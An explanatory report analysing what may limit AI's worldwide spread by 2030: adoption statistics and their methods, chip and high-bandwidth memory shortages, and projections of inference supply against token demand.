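# What limits the worldwide spread of AI by 2030: chips, electricity, robots, connectivity, institutions and trust

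## How far has AI spread, and what counts as a limit on its spread?

The diffusion of artificial intelligence (AI) is its spread through populations and economies, both in how many people use it and in how much they use it. The present wave began in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a language model. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces ChatGPT's growth from a million users after five days to 400 million by February 2025, a much faster start than that of the internet or the mobile phone. Models had improved enormously by the middle of 2026, but just under one in five of the world's working-age people used generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. Shortages of chips, electricity or robots, poor internet access, slow-changing organisations and distrust could all limit wider use between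 now and 2030.

Diffusion has two components that can change independently. Adoption is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all in a given period. Intensity of use is how much adopters use it, and for how much of their work. A shopkeeper who asks a chatbot one question a month and a programmer who uses it for most of each day's coding each count as one adopter, but the programmer may need thousands of times as much computing.

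Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. A company trains a model before releasing it, but inference happens every time someone uses the model, so the computing it takes grows with use. A token is a small piece of text that a language model reads or writes, often a short word or part of a longer one. Providers measure use in tokens and often charge by them. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by reading a set of files, changing them, running a test and trying again if the test fails. Each step requires more inference, and the model usually has to reread much of what came before, so an agent uses far more tokens than a chat answer.

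### Microsoft's count of users

Microsoft publishes the broadest figures on AI adoption, with estimates for 147 economies. It calls its measure "AI diffusion", but the measure is of adoption, defined as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in the period. In Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), that share was 17.8% for the world, 27.5% for the Global North (roughly, the richer countries) and 15.4% for the Global South (roughly, the poorer ones). The United Arab Emirates ranked first with 70.1%. The United States, home to most of the best-known AI companies, ranked 21st with 31.3%.

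Microsoft released a second-quarter edition on 21 September 2026. AI adoption among working-age people had risen to 18.8% worldwide and 33.0% in the United States, which was still in 21st place, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), an account of the edition by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
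| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

News reports disagree about the Emirates' second-quarter figure. IT之家 repeated the previous quarter's 70.1%, while the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) gave 73.3%. The higher number is almost certainly right, because Jassem (2026), in *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption*, reported that the country had increased its lead over second-placed Singapore. Singapore rose from 63.4% to 64.3%, so the lead would have shrunk if the Emirates had stayed at 70.1%.

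The gap between North and South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft reports, but has hardly changed in proportion. The North's adoption rate was 1.75 times the South's in the first half of 2025 and 1.78 times a year later, because adoption grew by about 25% in both. At its latest pace of 0.8 percentage points every three months, the South would need about two more years to reach the North's early 2025 level.

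World adoption rose by 1.5 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.0 in the second, but the difference may only reflect the lengths of the periods compared. If each adoption figure is an average over its period, the first gain covers about four and a half months, from the middle of a half-year to the middle of a quarter, and the second covers three, so both come to roughly one point a quarter. At that pace, adoption would reach about 37% by the end of 2030. This is not a forecast, because technologies seldom spread at a constant rate, but it shows how much faster adoption would have to grow for most working-age people to be using AI by then.

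### How Microsoft makes the estimate

Misra and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, start from Windows telemetry, the anonymised usage data that computers send to the company unless their owners opt out. They then multiply three quantities:

AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of population with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

The share of Microsoft users who use AI is based on visits to a list of services that includes ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. It excludes anyone with less than 90 minutes of usage in a month, because such infrequent users would pull the share down. Where unusually few people agree to send data, as in parts of Europe, the country's own figure is blended with the global average. If a country's opt-in rate is half the world average, the two figures get equal weight, so a raw share of 40% and a global average of 20% give an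 adjusted share of 30%.

To estimate device ownership, they count active Windows machines, divide by Windows's market share to estimate the total number of PCs and tablets, and divide again by the working-age population. They rescale the result so that the country with the fewest devices per person gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. The 0.1 floor, which is a modelling choice rather than a measured value, keeps estimates for the poorest countries from falling to almost zero.

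The last step is to add phone use. The researchers take the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in each country and assume that AI use follows it. If 10% of people use AI on a desktop and mobile traffic is one and a half times desktop traffic, they infer that 15% use it on a phone. To avoid counting people who do both twice, they treat the two habits as independent, subtract 10% of 15%, or 1.5 points, and arrive at 23.5%. They concede that the real overlap is probably larger and the total therefore slightly too high.

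The estimate is weakest for countries where most people go online only by phone. People who own a phone but no computer don't appear in the Windows data, so the researchers base their estimate for them on the behaviour of computer owners in the same country, who are likely to be richer and better educated. That could make the figure too high. But where a country's mobile ratio is more than 1.8 times its regional average, the researchers use the regional average instead, which could make the figure too low. It is hard to tell which error is bigger.

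Several countries have no figure of their own. In the 2025 data, Misra and colleagues gave Nigeria, Ghana, Mali and Niger a shared regional estimate of 8.71%. Telemetry is also sparse in Russia, Iran and parts of China, a caveat Our World in Data repeats in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). An error in China's figure would shift the world total because its population is so large.

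These problems get worse when researchers use the estimates in further calculations. Misra and colleagues divide AI use by internet access and calculate that 34% of connected people in Zambia and 33% in Pakistan use AI, which they take as a sign that access, more than demand, holds such countries back. They sensibly limit this argument to countries with their own estimates. The same division gives 55% for Burundi, one of the world's poorest countries, which has no estimate of its own and is assigned the East African average. The general point about access may well be right, but the precise percentages deserve less confidence.

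The figures are more reliable for changes over time than for levels, because the same scaling applies in each period. They don't measure how much each person uses AI, so someone who tried a chatbot briefly counts the same as someone who uses one all day. The list of services also excludes a bank's own assistant and a company's software that calls a model thousands of times an hour.

### A second measure, and what it adds on intensity

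Surveys don't depend on Windows, but people misremember what they do. The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, drew on surveys of more than 16,000 people in 2025 and 2026. IANS's *AI usage spreads rapidly in S. Korea but productivity gains remain limited* (2026) reports the bank's finding that 66.5% of employees used generative AI in 2026, up from 51.8% a year earlier. Microsoft's estimate for South Korea in the second quarter of 2026 was 40.6%.

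Much of that difference must come from who is in the sample. The Bank of Korea asked employees, while Microsoft's denominator includes students, the unemployed and people at home, so comparing the levels can't show which source is more accurate. The trends are similar, though. Microsoft's figure for South Korea rose by 14.7 points in about a year, from 25.9% in the first half of 2025, and the Bank of Korea's rose by the same amount. The exact match is luck, but two quite different methods did pick up the same surge. Both sources also place South Korea above the United States and Germany, for which the Bank of Korea cited separate research with rates of 43% and 31.5%.

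In the Korean survey, weekly AI use also rose from 5.9 hours to 8. If those hours are averages among users, total hours of AI use per employee rose by about 74% in a year, and slightly more than half of that growth came from people using AI for longer rather than from new users.

Among programmers, the gap between growth in AI use and growth in the number of users is much wider. Microsoft counted 83,000 pull requests (proposed changes to software) associated with AI agents on its code-sharing site GitHub in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, 28 times as many. World adoption rose by less than a fifth over roughly the same months. Pull requests are a crude measure of use, since an agent can produce many small ones. Coding is also the field in which agents have advanced most. Still, counting only users would have missed most of the growth in demand for computing.

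### What makes a limit bind

A binding constraint on AI's spread is the limit whose easing would increase deployment now, while easing the others would change little. Almost any input to AI is scarce, in that more would be welcome, but scarcity alone does not make an input a binding constraint.

Suppose a country's data centres can answer 100 million AI requests a day. The people and firms with a working connection and the money to pay could send 40 million. If everyone were connected, people and firms would have the skill, need and willingness to send 60 million. Actual use cannot exceed the lowest of these numbers, 40 million.

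| Situation | Data centres can answer | Connected users can send | People and firms are ready to send | Actual requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100m | 40m | 60m | 40m |
| Data centres double | 200m | 40m | 60m | 40m |
| Connections triple instead | 100m | 120m | 60m | 60m |
| Connections triple and readiness doubles | 100m | 120m | 120m | 100m |

Doubling the data centres does not raise use, because access is the limit. Tripling the connections raises use by half, at which point readiness becomes the limit. Data centres are the limit only in the last row, where the extra capacity that was useless at the start would help.

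The limits are less rigid than a minimum of three numbers, because providers and firms can partly work around them. A provider short of chips can serve a smaller model that needs less computing, and a firm whose staff adapt slowly can buy a product that requires less of them. Easing a limit that does not bind may therefore help a little, which is why the definition uses "change little" rather than "change nothing". The binding constraint also differs from one user to the next. It may be computing for a software company running thousands of agents and a phone signal for a farmer.

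### Supply, access and use

The limits fall into three groups. Chips, electricity for data centres and the capacity to build robots limit supply, which is how much AI the world can produce. Connectivity and price limit access, which is whether a particular person or firm can get the AI that exists. Organisations and trust limit use, which is what people do with AI they could already have. The groups overlap somewhat. For example, electricity limits supply at a data centre and access in a village that has none.

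Supply does not fully explain AI adoption. The United States has many AI companies and data centres, but its adoption rate is less than half that of the United Arab Emirates. Income does not explain this either. Misra and colleagues found a strong correlation between adoption and GDP per person (0.83, where 1 is a perfect match in rank), but adoption in the United States was lower than the trend predicts for its income. They suggest public sentiment, education, workplaces and regulation as possible reasons, but did not test any of them.

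Microsoft put the share of people with basic digital skills, which presuppose an internet connection, at 70.1% in the Global North and 48.2% in the Global South. Dividing each region's rate of AI use by that share gives a rough estimate of AI use among people with those skills, about 39% in the North and 32% in the South. This reduces the North's lead from a factor of 1.8 to 1.2, so most of the gap seems to come from differences in internet access and basic skills. The estimate deserves only modest weight because the underlying data come from different years and age groups. Still, in both regions well over half of the people with a connection and basic skills did not use AI, and expanding internet access alone would not change that.

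### How a shortage shows

A shortage of chips or power usually slows the addition of new AI capacity but leaves existing service in place, because the chips already in data centres keep running. If demand grows faster than capacity, providers have to decide who goes without. They can raise prices until the less valuable uses drop out, or hold prices steady and ration through usage caps, waiting lists, slower answers, or priority for customers with long contracts.

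Suppose a provider can process 100 billion tokens a day. Ten million people chat with its model, using 2,000 tokens each, for a total of 20 billion. Ten thousand firms run agents that would use 10 million tokens each, for a total of 100 billion. Demand exceeds capacity by 20 billion tokens, so the provider raises the price per token. Chat users barely notice, but the firms cut back to 8 million tokens each, which brings demand down to capacity. Adoption statistics would not show the effect of the shortage, because no user has left. The firms use AI less intensively, running less agent work than they would have at the old price.

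Microsoft's cloud-computing service, Azure, kept growing in the quarter to June 2026 despite capacity constraints (Futurum, *Microsoft Q4 FY 2026*, 2026). The company was also moving customers towards usage-based billing, under which they pay for what their AI tools consume as well as a fixed fee per person. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of customers using credits in this way for its Copilot assistant grew by more than 75% in the quarter to September, and that credit consumption by GitHub's agent features had more than doubled. Because usage-based billing charges for each additional task, it gives the heaviest users a reason to economise when capacity is tight. It does not prove a shortage, however. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented it as a way to tie spending to the value that agents deliver, and it would make commercial sense even with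 chips to spare.

Higher prices affect poorer users more. A bank that saves an hour of a lawyer's time can absorb a doubling in the cost of tokens, but a student or small trader in a developing economy (a low- or middle-income country other than China) often cannot. The free services these users depend on are also an obvious place for providers to tighten caps. A chip shortage can therefore limit poorer users' access to AI even where they have a signal and a phone.

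## How many AI chips can the world make?

The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, and buyers would take more if they could. The scarcest part since early 2025 has been high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. New memory factories will produce little before late 2027 or 2028, so until then the number of chips depends mostly on existing factories. Output after that is less certain, and annual output in 2030 could vary by a factor of about eight, depending on how much growth slows.

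### From wafer to server

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design most of the leading AI chips but manufacture none of them. Designing one takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The designer sends the finished files to a factory (a "fab"), which builds the circuits on wafers, thin discs of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. The fab then cuts each wafer into small rectangles called dies. Some dies have defects, so output depends on both the number of wafers and the yield, the share of dies that work.

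Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI and computing, covers the three main inputs to a chip in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) and estimates how much of each the four designers buy. The table adds server assembly to these inputs, and its times are approximate.

| Step | Main makers | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | TSMC (about 90% of advanced output) | Three years or more for a new factory |
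| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Two to three years for a new factory, less to convert a line |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | One to two years |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and others | Months |

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, broke ground on its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. That is slow, but processor wafers were not the main limit on AI chips in 2025, because TSMC's advanced factories also serve phones, PCs and network equipment. A designer that wanted more wafers could outbid a phone maker instead of waiting for a new factory. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 12% of the world's advanced processor output that year, compared with more than 90% of HBM and packaging capacity.

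That slack is limited. If AI's need for wafers doubled every year and total capacity stayed the same, AI's share of it would rise from 12% in 2025 to 96% in 2028. Capacity is growing, so the shortage should come later, but Nvidia's new Rubin chips are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, where AI will take a larger share of the production lines. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported that advanced processor capacity was already tight by July 2026 and that orders were spilling over to other manufacturers.

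HBM comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron. A processor running a language model must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory as it generates text, and it sits idle if they arrive too slowly. Designers have therefore added more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, just over twice as much as its older H200.

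Advanced packaging joins the processor to the memory. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the two sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with wiring dense enough to carry data quickly between them. Packaging was the tightest step in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's capacity. TSMC increased that capacity nearly fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. It could do so without the most advanced manufacturing machines because interposer wiring is much coarser than the circuits on a processor. The expansion eased the problem, but Chen found packaging still tight in July 2026.

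TSMC fabricates the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, then build the chips into servers and racks along with networking, power supplies and cooling. They can add assembly lines in months because they mostly assemble parts that other companies make, but one missing part can delay a whole rack. Servers also contain ordinary memory and flash storage, so a shortage of either affects AI as well as laptops.

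### Why memory ran short

HBM and ordinary computer memory are both DRAM, the fast working memory in every phone and PC, and makers produce them from the same kind of wafer. But a wafer yields far fewer gigabytes of HBM than of ordinary memory. Each HBM die needs thousands of tiny vertical wires through the silicon, which take up room that could otherwise store data. The maker then stacks eight, twelve or more dies, and one bad die or joint can ruin the stack. If each of 12 layers has a 99% chance of being sound, only 89% of the stacks will work. Micron told investors in 2024 that its HBM needed about three times as many wafers as DDR5, the current standard for ordinary memory, to produce the same number of gigabytes.

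Switching a production line to HBM therefore removes more memory from the market than it adds. Suppose a company makes 100 units of ordinary memory and moves 30% of its wafers to HBM. It then makes 70 units of ordinary memory and the equivalent of 10 units of HBM. Its output of ordinary memory falls by 30% and its total output by 20%, even though it uses as many wafers as before.

Makers switched to HBM because it paid better. AI companies had only three suppliers and were spending heavily. Micron estimates the HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. US export controls cut off most Chinese demand at the end of 2024, but the four American designers more than made up for it and were using nearly all the world's HBM by the second half of 2025. Their annual spending on chip components rose from $22 billion to $52 billion, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.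 Memory's share of the total rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Ordinary memory then became scarce too. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $8.70 under contract in October 2025 and $48 by September 2026. Gerry Chen, who runs the Taiwanese memory company Team Group, said his company could not get enough memory under its contracts and was paying 30% to 50% more on the spot market. The higher prices have also made phones and PCs more expensive.

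DDR5 memory rose from about $4 a gigabyte in October 2025 to $24 in September 2026. If HBM uses three times as much wafer area per gigabyte, a memory maker had to charge roughly $13 a gigabyte for HBM in October 2025 to earn as much per wafer as it would from DDR5, and $72 in September 2026, before counting the extra cost of stacking. Converting another production line to HBM is therefore much less clearly worthwhile than it was, and AI companies that want more HBM now have to compete with buyers of ordinary memory.

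The lasting remedy is more factories, which are slow to build. A maker has to put up the building and its clean rooms, install the machines and then adjust the process until enough dies work. The most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, come from a single company, ASML of the Netherlands. Memory makers also cut investment during the 2023 price slump, so they had less new capacity on the way when AI demand took off. Willy Shih, a Harvard Business School professor whom Herbst cites, expects new factories to reach volume production only in late 2027 or 2028. HBM has to arrive at the packaging plant at least eight weeks before an AI chip ships, so a factory that reaches volume at the end of 2027 adds nothing to chip sales until 2028.

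Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the ASML machines that would go in them. Such funding can get a factory started sooner, but it does much less to speed up the work once construction has begun.

### When might the shortage end?

The International Energy Agency said in April 2026 that the shortage would last at least until the end of 2027, and in May Epoch AI reported that it expected much the same. Forecasts from the autumn put the end later. Micron expected the squeeze to tighten through 2028 (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). Team Group's Chen expects the worst of it to last until the middle of 2027 and doesn't expect supply to match demand before the second half of 2028. SK Hynix has talked of a shortage until 2030. Samsung also expects it to last for years because complex manufacturing slows new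 capacity (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*).

These later forecasts come from memory sellers, which are profiting greatly from the shortage. Team Group's gross margin, for example, reached 49.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Sellers also have a reason to talk up scarcity, because worried customers sign long contracts at high prices. But customers are committing their own money on the same expectation. *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reports that by August makers had largely finished negotiating who would get their 2027 output. SK Hynix has long-term agreements covering more than half its capacity for both 2027 and 2028. A shortage through 2027 looks very likely. The 2030 date is far more speculative, since it depends on how many factories the makers build and whether AI companies keep increasing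 their spending.

There is a real chance that supply will exceed demand instead. In July 2026 investors were already asking whether record spending on data centres would end in oversupply (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*). *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity. Samsung is investing $34 billion in HBM, and *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks* (Castellano, 2026) argues that the glut may come only when the new plants start up. Shih has warned that memory booms have always ended once the new supply arrived.

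Suppose buyers want 100 units of memory and three makers supply 30 each. Each maker sees a gap of 10 units and builds a factory to fill it, so two or three years later they can produce 120 together. Unless demand has grown by 20% by then, the price falls. It can fall a long way, because most of the cost of a memory factory is in building it, and the owner will usually keep running it as long as the price covers materials, power and staff.

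A memory glut would help AI spread at first. If HBM prices halved, the component cost of an AI chip would fall by nearly a third. A glut caused by a collapse in AI investment would help less, because fewer companies would be buying chips at any price. Later, a glut would reduce supply. Memory makers stop building new capacity when they lose money, as they did in 2023, and cuts in 2028 would leave the world short of new capacity in 2030 or 2031.

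### What current growth implies for 2030

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip went into mass use, it grew roughly sixfold. Growth shows signs of having slowed further since 2024, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its July quarter.

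Computing power grows both because companies make more chips and because each chip becomes more powerful. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, increased its shipments by about 65% in one quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimates that the total computing power of these shipments doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100 chips, because the newer chips were more powerful.

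In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that chip companies had sold AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. It also estimated that this total had been growing about 3.3 times a year, which implies that about 10 million of those were sold in 2025. If sales grew 2.5 times in 2026, they would reach 25 million, and the total would reach 40 million by the end of the year. The table continues this rough projection from there to 2030 at different growth rates, ignoring chips that fail or that owners retire.

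| Growth in annual sales after 2026 | Sales in 2030 (H100-equivalents) | Total sold by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year | 980 million | 1.6 billion |
| 2 times a year | 400 million | 790 million |
| 1.5 times a year | 127 million | 345 million |
| No growth | 25 million | 140 million |

Sales in 2030 would be 39 times those of 2026 at the current growth rate, but only 5 times if they grew by a factor of 1.5 each year. Even if sales did not grow, the total stock of chips would more than triple, because factories would keep adding to it every year.

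The top row would be extremely expensive. The four designers' spending on components rose about 2.4 times in 2025, almost as fast as computing power, so most of the growth came from higher spending rather than cheaper computing. Even if chips give 30% more computing per dollar of components each year, component spending would have to rise from $52 billion in 2025 to about $1.4 trillion in 2030 to reach the top row. That excludes servers, buildings and electricity. Doubling sales each year would require component spending of about $560 billion in 2030, and multiplying them by 1.5 each year would require about $180 billion.

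Growth of 1.5 to 2 times a year looks more plausible than 2.5 times, especially with memory chips in short supply through at least 2027. At that rate, the world would have 9 to 20 times as much AI computing power at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. This estimate is a judgement based on costs and factories, and measured growth has not clearly slowed yet.

H100-equivalents also count only calculations per second, while inference depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an index that includes both shows the capacity to run agents growing 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for raw computing power. Some of the extra spending on HBM has therefore paid for inference capacity that the table doesn't show.

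### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether the computing used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It considered four possible limits: electricity, chips, training data and the "latency wall", a limit on training speed due to the many steps that must happen in sequence. It concluded that by 2030 a developer could probably train a model with about 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It expected electricity to become the limit first and chip manufacturing second.

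The study correctly identified packaging and HBM as the two constraints on chip production at the time. Based on manufacturers' expansion plans, it projected enough capacity by 2030 for a single training run to use 100 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. Packaging capacity then nearly doubled in 2025 and stopped being the main bottleneck, while HBM, which had been one of several constraints, became the one that limited how many chips could be finished.

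Total output has still kept up with the forecast. The study assumed that one company could gather 10% to 40% of the available supply for a single run, so a run using 100 million H100-equivalents would require a world total of 250 million to 1 billion. Growth of 1.5 or 2 times a year would put the total within that range, and the current rate would put it above it. But at the 1.5 rate, a developer would need nearly 30% of all the AI computing power ever sold to reach 100 million.

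## Will there be enough computing power to meet demand?

Nine to twenty times as much AI computing power by the end of 2030 would be far more than chatbots need, but it could still be too little for agents. Tokens per second is the natural unit for comparing supply with demand. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that the Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second. That capacity was growing about 3.4 times a year, and demand about 10 times.

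### How a rack of chips produces tokens

AI chips answer a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, they process everything the user has sent and store intermediate results in a working memory called the KV cache. In the second, called decoding, they generate the answer one token at a time. Both stages require the chips to do calculations and move data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the processors. The chips can calculate and move data at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long each stage takes.

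Emberson and Sevilla use the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters that anyone can download, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second from memory, so reading them all once takes about 0.87 milliseconds.

To read a request, the rack loads the model once and applies it to all 8,000 tokens together. The calculations take about 1 millisecond per request. Reading 100 requests therefore takes about 100 milliseconds of calculation but still only about 1 millisecond of data movement, so calculation speed limits reading.

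When the model writes an answer, by contrast, each token depends on the one before it, so the rack has to load the model again for every token. This takes a total of 868 milliseconds over a 1,000-token answer, whether 100 or 400 people are waiting. The rack also has to fetch each user's KV cache for every token, which adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user over the answer. The calculations for one token are small, so the processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

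Providers therefore serve many users in one batch, because loading the model once is enough to produce a token for each of them. They also use the processors to handle new requests while data for earlier answers is moving from memory. For a batch of B users, moving data takes 869 + 0.5B milliseconds and calculation takes 1.5B milliseconds. Because the two overlap, the batch takes as long as the slower one. The two times are equal at about 870 users.

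| Users in the batch | Time to finish | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 1.07 s | 374,000 | 935 |
| 870 | 1.31 s | 667,000 | 766 |
| 1,740 | 2.61 s | 667,000 | 383 |

When an expensive rack serves up to 870 users at once, each extra user slows the others only slightly. Beyond that, doubling the number of users halves each user's speed. A provider with only 100 users at a time gets a sixth of the possible output from the same rack, which gives busy providers a large cost advantage over small ones.

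Real racks are slower than this. Emberson and Sevilla compared their formulas with 111 test runs and found that chips reached about 65% of their rated calculation speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and that each token took an extra 5 milliseconds. These corrections cut the estimate for one rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. The estimate already includes speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in one pass. Speculative decoding helps only when memory is the bottleneck.

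Longer requests sharply reduce output. The model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation for these comparisons grows with the square of the request's length, and the KV cache grows too. The table shows results for all 48,000 racks of GB200 and newer GB300 chips.

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Output per second, all racks | Output per person on Earth per month |
|---|---|---|
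| 8,000 | 20 billion | about 7 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | about 2 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | about 150,000 |

Making a request 16 times as long reduces output by a factor of 40. This mainly affects agents, because an average coding-agent request is about 25,000 tokens long and some sessions run to several hundred thousand. The size of the reduction also depends on the model's design. A September 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* found that the delay before the first token grew with the square of the request's length in two GPT-5.6 models, but almost in proportion to length in Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

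### When would demand overtake supply?

No one publishes a count of the tokens people would buy at today's prices, so Emberson and Sevilla used proxies. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, of which about 130 million would be output if its requests average 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens. The newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Both figures had grown roughly tenfold in a year.

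They also estimated how many tokens programmers might use. Of about 30 million programmers worldwide, 47%, or 14 million, used AI daily in 2025. Meta's employees averaged about a million output tokens a day, and at that rate the 14 million would need about 200 million tokens a second. Apple reportedly allows some engineers to spend up to $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If every daily user spent that much, demand would be about 4 billion tokens a second.

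That upper figure is too high as an estimate of current demand. It is based on 14 million people normally spending the maximum allowed for some engineers at one very rich company, which would total about $1.5 trillion a year. The lower figure may be too low for programmers, since Meta's average includes staff who don't write code.

If supply S grows 3.4 times a year and demand D grows 10 times, they meet after t years, when S × 3.4^t = D × 10^t. Taking logarithms gives

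t = ln(S/D) / ln(10/3.4)

If supply (S) is 20 billion tokens a second and demand (D) is 4 billion, demand catches up with supply in about 1.5 years (t = 1.61 / 1.08). If supply is 6 billion, demand catches up in under five months.

| Supply at the start | Demand of 200 million | Demand of 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 6 billion | 3.2 years | 0.4 years |
| 500 million | 0.8 years | Already short |

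The estimated dates when demand overtakes supply range from before the end of 2025 to early 2030. The middle row fits best because it assumes requests of 25,000 tokens, a typical length for programmers, whom the demand figures describe. If demand is 1 billion tokens a second, between the two extremes, that row puts the date about 1.7 years after the end of 2025, in the second half of 2027. After that, providers would have to raise prices or ration computing power.

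### How far to trust the date

Supply and demand for computing power both grow exponentially, so even large errors in the starting figures only moderately change the date when demand overtakes supply. Doubling the supply estimate delays that date by less than eight months, and halving the estimate brings it forward by the same amount.

Several of the estimate's omissions largely cancel out. It counts only GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Adding the rest, mostly older Nvidia chips and those of Google and Amazon, would delay the crossing by about ten months if they served models equally well. But the estimate also assumes that every chip it counts is available to answer requests. The leading developers use much of their computing power for research and training, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts alongside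 inference, and Google and Meta also need chips to recommend videos and choose advertisements. If half of all capacity went to these other uses, the crossing would come eight months sooner.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025 but had only 12 to 16 million in operation, because installation takes three to six months. If the same share of Blackwell racks was waiting to be installed, demand would overtake supply another two and a half to six months sooner.

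The estimate for agents is probably too low for a different reason. Emberson and Sevilla treat each request as new, so the rack reads all of it from the beginning. In a long agent session, most of each request repeats the previous one, and a provider can keep the KV cache and reuse it. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that runs the tests Emberson and Sevilla used, points out that single-turn tests omit this reuse. Emberson and Sevilla allow for it when they convert Apple's dollars into tokens, assuming that 80% of the input comes from a cache at a lower price. Using the same assumption for supply would raise the figures for long requests considerably, although storing so many caches takes up scarce memory.

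The supply estimate assumes that everyone uses Kimi K2.6, so it could be too high or too low. Kimi was the most capable open model in May, but its score of 152 on Epoch AI's capabilities index is far below the 174 that Bogaart and colleagues report for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. If the leading models need twice as much computing per token, supply is half as large for people who insist on using them. Many others can use a model smaller than Kimi, which would increase supply.

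The growth rate of supply also depends on the measure. Li reported the yearly growth in agent capacity, the better measure for agents, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026). If demand starts at 1 billion and supply at 6 billion, demand would overtake supply at that rate 2.3 years after the end of 2025, in the spring of 2028. With the 2.6-fold growth in raw computing power, this would happen after 1.3 years, in 2027.

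Tenfold growth in demand is the least safe assumption. If it continued from 200 million tokens a second until the end of 2030, demand would reach 20 trillion tokens a second, or about 2,400 for every person alive. At Kimi K2.6's price of $4 per million output tokens, a year of that usage would cost about twenty times the world's annual economic output. Demand at a fixed price has to slow long before then, but it could overtake supply before it slows.

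Computing power may be sufficient to meet demand before 2030. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate from projected memory shipments that two years of chip production could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models, or billions using cheaper ones. These agents could easily work more hours than all the knowledge workers in the United States. Organisations would have to find that much work for them and check the results, and Li and Bye ask whether the work exists.

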